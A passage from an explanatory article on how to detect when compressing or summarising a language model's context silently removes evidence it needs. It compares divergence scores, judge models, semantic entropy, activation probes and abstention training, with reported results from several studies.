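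Internal knowledge doesn't explain most of the unchanged answers. In 751 pairs with unchanged answers, the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of an entity that links the facts. The reader could answer correctly without any context in only 87 of these pairs. Some of the other answers may have come from clues in the remaining text, and some were wrong from the start. Lei and Liu didn't trace all of them.

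They also calculated the score from different parts of the vocabulary. Among the pairs with unchanged answers, it passed 73.2% using only the ten most probable tokens, 81.0% using the top 1,000, and 82.3% using all tokens (a slightly different average from the 82.7% above). It still passed 82.4% without the 1,000 most probable tokens, so the lost evidence affects the probabilities of thousands of tokens that the model would almost never give as an answer. The same comparison passed 82.5% when applied to the model's final internal state, from which the model calculates the token scores, so the change is already present before the output.

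### Inside real compressor outputs

Real compressors rarely delete just one sentence. LLMLingua-2, for example, drops individual words throughout a text without seeing the question. For a second test, Lei and Liu took texts that LLMLingua-2 had shortened to half their length and made two versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the supporting words that the compressor had kept with unrelated words that it had dropped. In the other, they replaced the same number of unrelated words in the same way. They kept all the prompts exactly the same length.

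The table shows how often each measure gave the version without evidence the higher score. The last column covers cases where the answer was the same with the original text, the compressor's output and both edited versions.

| Measure | All pairs | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SELD | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| LUMINA, adapted | 70.0% | 60.9% |
| Answer-likelihood drop | 75.0% | 61.7% |

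The drop did much better over all pairs than in the first test, because losing the supporting words often changed the answer. Losing them lowered the models' F1 scores by 25 to 34 points on average compared with the control. When the answer stayed the same, the drop was still better than chance. Losing many supporting words can make an answer less probable without changing it.

SELD also did better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence when LLMLingua-2 kept 25% or 75% of the text, and with a fifth reader model, Granite 3.3 8B. SELD passed 73.3% of 258 pairs for Provence, a compressor that removes whole sentences, compared with 60.7% for the divergence. Too few of those pairs had unchanged answers to support any claim about silent loss.

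The requirement of equal length limits these results. Only 3,702 of 9,656 combinations of question and reader qualified at the 50% setting. Qualifying HotpotQA questions had fewer supporting sentences than the excluded ones, and qualifying 2WikiMultiHopQA questions had shorter contexts. Among qualifying questions, SELD's advantage held across different amounts of supporting text, but the excluded questions could behave differently.

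MuSiQue is the closest match to the travel guide case. Lei and Liu compared each of its officially unanswerable contexts with an equally long control that kept the necessary paragraphs. Across all questions, SELD beat the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 7.8 points. On the 141 questions that the model still answered correctly in the unanswerable context, SELD passed 67.2% and the divergence 58.1%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.5 to 19.6 points, so SELD's advantage on these questions isn't established.

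### Why the order reverses for lost answers

In a different test, Lei and Liu examined which measure best detects that compression has destroyed a good answer. They used two reader models and compressed texts from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. They counted an answer as lost if its F1 score was at least 50 out of 100 with the full text and fell to 0 with the compressed one.

| Measure | Silent loss, pass rate | Lost answer, AUROC |
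|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 50.0% | 0.967–0.978 |
| Answer-likelihood drop | 53.9% | 0.814–0.839 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 70.3% | 0.812–0.832 |
| SELD | 82.7% | 0.718–0.786 |

SELD was best at detecting silent loss and worst at detecting lost answers. When a good answer is lost, the model almost always writes a different one. Answer agreement measures this change directly, while SELD gives the top answer no more weight than any other token in the vocabulary.

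The contract example shows that a changed answer can have little effect on SELD. When the model switches from "10" to "30", the answer-likelihood drop is large, at 4.57, and the log-probability of "30" rises by about as much. If nothing else changed, the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, and the centred log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 2, SELD would be about 0.00005, far below the 0.0009 for the harmless deletion in the Herbert Lang example. A real change of answer usually comes with many other changes in the distribution, which is presumably why SELD's AUROC is still well above 0.5.

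SELD also uses only the first token, so it might miss a change that comes later in the answer, such as from "10 days" to "10 weeks". Answer agreement would detect this change.

Because the two measures detect different problems, Lei and Liu combined them by converting each score to a percentile rank and averaging the two ranks. The task was to flag a text if the answer had changed, or if it had stayed the same after a supporting sentence was lost. On questions not used to set the percentiles, the combination improved the AUROC by 2.8 points over SELD alone and by 16.2 over answer agreement alone (on a scale from 0 to 100). For an engineer who currently checks only whether the answer changed, adding SELD requires one more pass through the reader model for each compressed text, which took about 30 milliseconds with Qwen2.5 1.5B on short prompts.

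### Without a matched control

The pass rates come from pairs in which someone has already marked the evidence. An engineer usually has one original and one compressed text, and needs to know whether a SELD score of, say, 0.003 is concerning. No general threshold exists, because the score also depends on how much the model's output reacts to any deletion from that context.

Lei and Liu compared unedited outputs of the compressor LLMLingua-2 for different questions, with unchanged answers and similar lengths, to see whether the output that had lost more evidence scored higher. SELD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the adapted LUMINA score all did about as well as chance. Lei and Liu therefore say that comparisons across questions would need a separate calibration for each question. One attempt at this divided the score by its value for a harmless deletion from the same context. On the LongBench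 texts, this made SELD worse at detecting lost answers, by 5.0 AUROC points for one model and 7.8 for the other.

Choosing among several compressed versions for one question avoids comparing scores across questions, but SELD had no advantage there either. Lei and Liu picked the version with the lowest score on each measure from four candidates. The average F1 score was 50.8 with SELD, 51.0 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 43.3 with a random choice. The candidates differed in length, so all the measures may partly have favoured longer texts.

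The method also requires the original context and the probabilities of all tokens. A program has the original text while compressing it, but a model that later receives only the shortened version doesn't. Engineers can read the probabilities from models they run themselves, but many commercial services don't provide all of them. The readers in these tests had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and answered English questions that require several facts, so the results may not carry over to larger models, other languages or other tasks. No independent group is known to have replicated the results.

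SELD also needs a known question, but an agent has no such question when it summarizes its history. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a check that uses the agent's next steps instead. While one process writes the summary, the agent keeps working with the full history. A judge compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime, and either accepts the summary or returns a diagnosis for correcting it. This check can reveal that the summary lacks something the agent has just used, but not something the agent will need only much later.

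## Which other methods detect missing context?

SELD and the other paired tests can't help when a system has only a summary or a few search results. An evaluator then has to rely on the question, the context and the model. The available methods differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a judge model | The question and the context | One call to the judge |
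| Sample several answers | Repeated text answers | Often ten answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Read activations | The model's internal values and labelled examples | A small classifier |
| Train the model to decline | Permission to change its weights, and labelled examples | None after training |

An outside evaluator of a commercial model normally can't see its activations or change its weights, but the first two methods can work with text alone.

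### Asking a model whether the context is enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a judge can apply it without an answer key. A false context can therefore be sufficient. For example, an outdated contract with a 14-day notice period would be sufficient for a question about the notice period, because it gives a definite answer.

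A context that allows several answers is insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro judges whether the context is sufficient. It is prompted to list the smaller questions it must answer first, including any hidden assumptions, then answer each one and give a verdict. On 115 deliberately difficult cases labelled by people, it was right 93.0% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 87.0% without. With the example, it made eight errors, and in four of them it accepted an insufficient context.

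A smaller judge, FLAMe, reached 87.8% at a lower cost. FLAMe can't process long texts, so Joren and colleagues split the context into 1,600-token pieces and count the whole context as sufficient if any one piece is. This method could wrongly reject a context that has all the needed facts but spreads them across pieces.

The same 115 cases show how often models answer when they shouldn't. The table covers the 52 with insufficient context.

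| Model | Wrong | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

These models date from 2024, and with so few questions their order means little. But none of them declined reliably.

Declining whenever the judge finds the context insufficient would also lose correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 41% to 50% of such questions on three larger question sets. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to the model's internal knowledge. Others were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, or cases where the context supplied one fact and the model knew the rest.

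They therefore combine the judge's verdict with the model's confidence. If c is the confidence and s is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 for an insufficient one, a logistic regression estimates the probability of a wrong answer:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 c+\beta_2 s)}}$$

The system declines to answer when this estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the three weights are 3, −4 and −1.5, and a model answers "30" to the contract question with a confidence of 0.95. The estimate is 0.09 if the judge accepts the context and 0.31 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would decline to answer when the notice clause is missing, even though the model is equally confident in both cases.

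The confidence here comes from the model's judgment of its own answers, not from the loss. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. Doing this was too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

Adding the verdict improved Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% when the system answered only the safest questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of questions. Both comparisons hold the share of questions answered fixed. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the verdict a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence alone could predict most of the errors.

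### Looking for omissions with both texts in view

A judge deciding whether context is sufficient to answer a question can use the question to work out what to look for. Without a question, finding what a summary left out is harder, even if the judge can read the original.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest version of this task. A model sees a poem, a list of numbers or a code change, both in full and with about 10% of the lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for some of the 14 models tested. F1 combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were really missing.

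| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has the 2025 models at the top, so it provides no evidence about the much stronger models released since.

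Three of the models did far better when Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, with F1 scores of about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or a program even without the original.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. An evaluator can't add these markers without already knowing where the gaps are. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task.

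An ordinary file-comparison program would solve AbsenceBench perfectly, because the remaining lines are unchanged. When the shorter text is reworded, the task needs a model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder case with medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differ in one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, it contains an added or altered fact. A judge model read the transcript and scored each note.

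Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically mostly changed how readily the judge flagged notes and did less to improve how well it distinguished good notes from bad ones.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. The model then had to decide whether a particular fact was present, which is a narrower question than what is missing. One version, which checks each fact separately, flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that does everything in one call flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. Both versions missed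 most omissions, and both failed when the note repeated the removed fact under another heading.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Two smaller Qwen2.5 models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries researchers had added, but only 10% and 15% of the correct entries they had deleted. The 72-billion-parameter version recovered 37.5% of the deletions, but also proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions per complete list. A bare question such as "Is anything missing from this summary?" is therefore a poor check on a compressed context. A list of facts that the summary must contain gives the judge specific items to check.

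### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Semantic entropy looks for uncertainty in the answers themselves. It takes four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with sampling turned on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language model usually makes this comparison.
3. Estimate the probability of each group from its share of the answers. Some versions use token probabilities here instead.
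4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

With P_k for the probability of group k, the result is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$$

The following invented results, with ten answers to the contract question in each case, show what the grouping does.

| Situation | Ten sampled answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in view | "10" six times, "ten days" four times | 0.67 | 0 |
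| Clause missing, hesitant model | "30" three times, "thirty days" twice, "10" twice, "14" twice, "60" once | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Clause missing, strong default | "30" ten times | 0 | 0 |

Grouping removes the false alarm in the first row, where the model only varies its wording. The hesitant model still has a high value because its answers disagree. The last row has the same value as the first because the model always gives the same wrong answer.

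More samples don't solve this problem. If the model with the strong default gives "30" a probability of 0.95, all ten answers will be "30" about 60% of the time. If the model with the clause gives "10" a probability of 0.97, all ten of its answers will be "10" about 74% of the time. Further sampling would only estimate these high probabilities more precisely. Wu and Xiao found stable errors on redefined words, which shows that this case is not rare.

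Like the loss, semantic entropy can also be high simply because a question has several good answers, since correct answers that name different desert animals fall into different groups. It also takes much more computation than the loss, which needs only one answer. Sampling ten answers requires ten runs of text generation and up to 45 comparisons between pairs. Nguyen, Gupta and Le's comparison with the average loss suggests that the extra computation doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

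### Reading the model's activations

Anyone who runs an open model can also look at its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to predict from these numbers whether an answer was correct, using six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the six models on TriviaQA, where they answered without documents.

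| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the more common outcome | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| The model states its confidence after answering | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Classifier on activations at the first answer token, best layer | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Classifier on the token probabilities implied by each layer | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The paper's main claim is an accuracy of about 75% from the first answer token alone. That is 11 percentage points better than always predicting the more common outcome, so the method is useful but far from dependable.

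The last method in the table converts the state of every layer into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A classifier then receives the entropy of each distribution, the loss of the token the model chose, and two measures of that token's rank. The entropy and loss from the final layer mattered most, so this classifier relies heavily on the same output probabilities as the own-answer loss. The earlier layers also add useful information, since classifiers that used only those layers had higher AUROCs than classifiers that used only the final layer.

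Liu and colleagues also measure how much a context helps. Their contextual log-likelihood gain is the correct answer's total log-probability with the context minus its total log-probability without any context. It resembles the answer-likelihood drop, but it compares the full context with no context instead of a compressed one, and it doesn't divide by the answer's length. For the contract model that defaults to "30", the notice clause would produce a large gain and a passage about parking almost none. A running system can't compute this measure because it requires the correct answer.

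Their substitute is a score computed from the model's activations. It adds a measure of how closely the model's internal state resembles the context tokens it attends to most, and subtracts a measure of how strongly the layers associated with internal knowledge change the prediction. To test it, they paired the correct document for a question with a copy in which a language model had replaced the answer with a wrong one. Averaged over four models, the correct document scored higher than the altered copy 79.2% of the time and higher than an irrelevant document 84.3% of the time.

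When the models were instead asked to rate their confidence, they gave a higher rating with the correct document than with the altered one only about 20% of the time. Ties may partly explain the low figure, because a rating of 90 out of 100 for both documents counts as a failure. Both tests compare two documents for the same question, so neither provides a threshold for deciding whether a single document lacks the answer.

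In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that reads a text in steps of 10% and stops as soon as the model has enough to answer. After each step, small classifiers judge this from five attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. Xie and colleagues chose the heads that best predicted whether the text so far included the last fact needed.

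| Model | F1, asking the model | F1, reading attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

Asking the smallest model whether it had enough text worked poorly, although its activations contained a usable signal. The advantage of using activations over asking was smaller for larger models, so asking may be good enough for them.

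Position probably explains part of these scores. Every text contained the answer, and its location varied evenly from beginning to end. A classifier that could tell how far it had read would get an F1 of about 75 by accepting everything after the halfway point.

The method reduced the amount of text the model read by a quarter and raised average accuracy from 37.9% to 39.2%. With Qwen2.5 14B on long texts, it took 8.1 seconds per question, compared with 9.0 for reading everything and 10.5 for asking the model at each step. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, it was slower than reading everything.

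Xie and colleagues built the system to save time, not to warn about missing information. If the classifiers never classify the text as sufficient, the system reads to the end and answers anyway. An engineer could use that outcome as a warning, but would first have to test the classifiers on texts that don't contain the answer.

### Training the model to decline

A model may still answer after detecting that context is missing. Joren and colleagues tried to prevent this by training Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. But on HotpotQA, the share of questions the model declined fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%.

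The training data may explain this. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions that Joren and colleagues drew on had sufficient context, so roughly 700 of the 2,000 examples still trained the model to answer without enough evidence. They also kept the model version with the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely decline to answer.

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, chose the training target for each example according to whether the evidence had survived. They started with MuSiQue questions that require two facts and used a compressor to decide which tokens of the context to keep. For each short phrase the answer depends on, they calculated the share of its tokens that survived:

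$$\rho = \frac{\text{surviving tokens of the phrase}}{\text{all tokens of the phrase}}$$

The target was the correct answer if ρ was at least 0.8 for every phrase, and a fixed refusal if ρ was below 0.3 for any phrase. The training data excluded the cases in between. For a typical three-token phrase, the model therefore learned to answer only if all three tokens survived and to refuse only if none did.

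One method trains about 10 million added parameters on roughly 2,600 examples and leaves the original weights of Qwen2.5 7B unchanged. The trained model needs neither the original text nor a second run when it answers. One example question is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The correct answer is Mike Medavoy. With his name removed from the text, the model without this training answered "Kevin Smith" when it should have declined to answer.

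On 366 test cases without the evidence, training cut the number of confident wrong answers from 232 to 7. This result is less impressive than it looks because most of these texts had lost at least 70% of their tokens. A rule that ignores the content and refuses whenever less than 80% of a text remains would respond correctly in 93% of all 463 test cases, compared with 84% to 86% for the trained models.

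Texts cut to half their length are a fairer test, since 22 of these 48 cases kept the evidence and 26 didn't. The untrained model responded correctly in 44% of them, or 54% when told to decline if the evidence was insufficient. A model trained on the outputs of several compressors responded correctly in 69%. Across four compressors, however, training beat the instruction by only 7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

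Training had a clearer advantage when 80% of the text remained. The instruction made the model refuse 49% of the questions it could have answered, while the trained model refused 10% of them. In another test, with 22 answerable questions, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari kept either the half of the text that the compressor ranked highest or the half it ranked lowest. The trained model refused all 22 questions when given the lowest-ranked half. Both halves were the same length, so the model was responding to the content and not only to how much text was left.

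In these tests, the model read the surviving tokens as a new prompt. Many real systems instead process the full text and then delete part of the stored results, which was much harder for the model. Even when the evidence had survived, the untrained model answered only 4 of 97 questions correctly. After training under these conditions, it answered 24 correctly.

The labels also have a weakness, because they record only whether the key phrases survived and not whether the remaining text still connects them to the question. On 400 examples, a judge model agreed with the labels 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the answer was still in the text but the sentence linking it to the question was gone, as in Hu and colleagues' example of Tim DuBois and McDonald County.

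The hardest cases were texts that had lost little except the evidence needed for the answer. A contract missing only its notice period would be an example. With 80% of the tokens kept, three separately trained versions of the model gave confident wrong answers to the same four questions.
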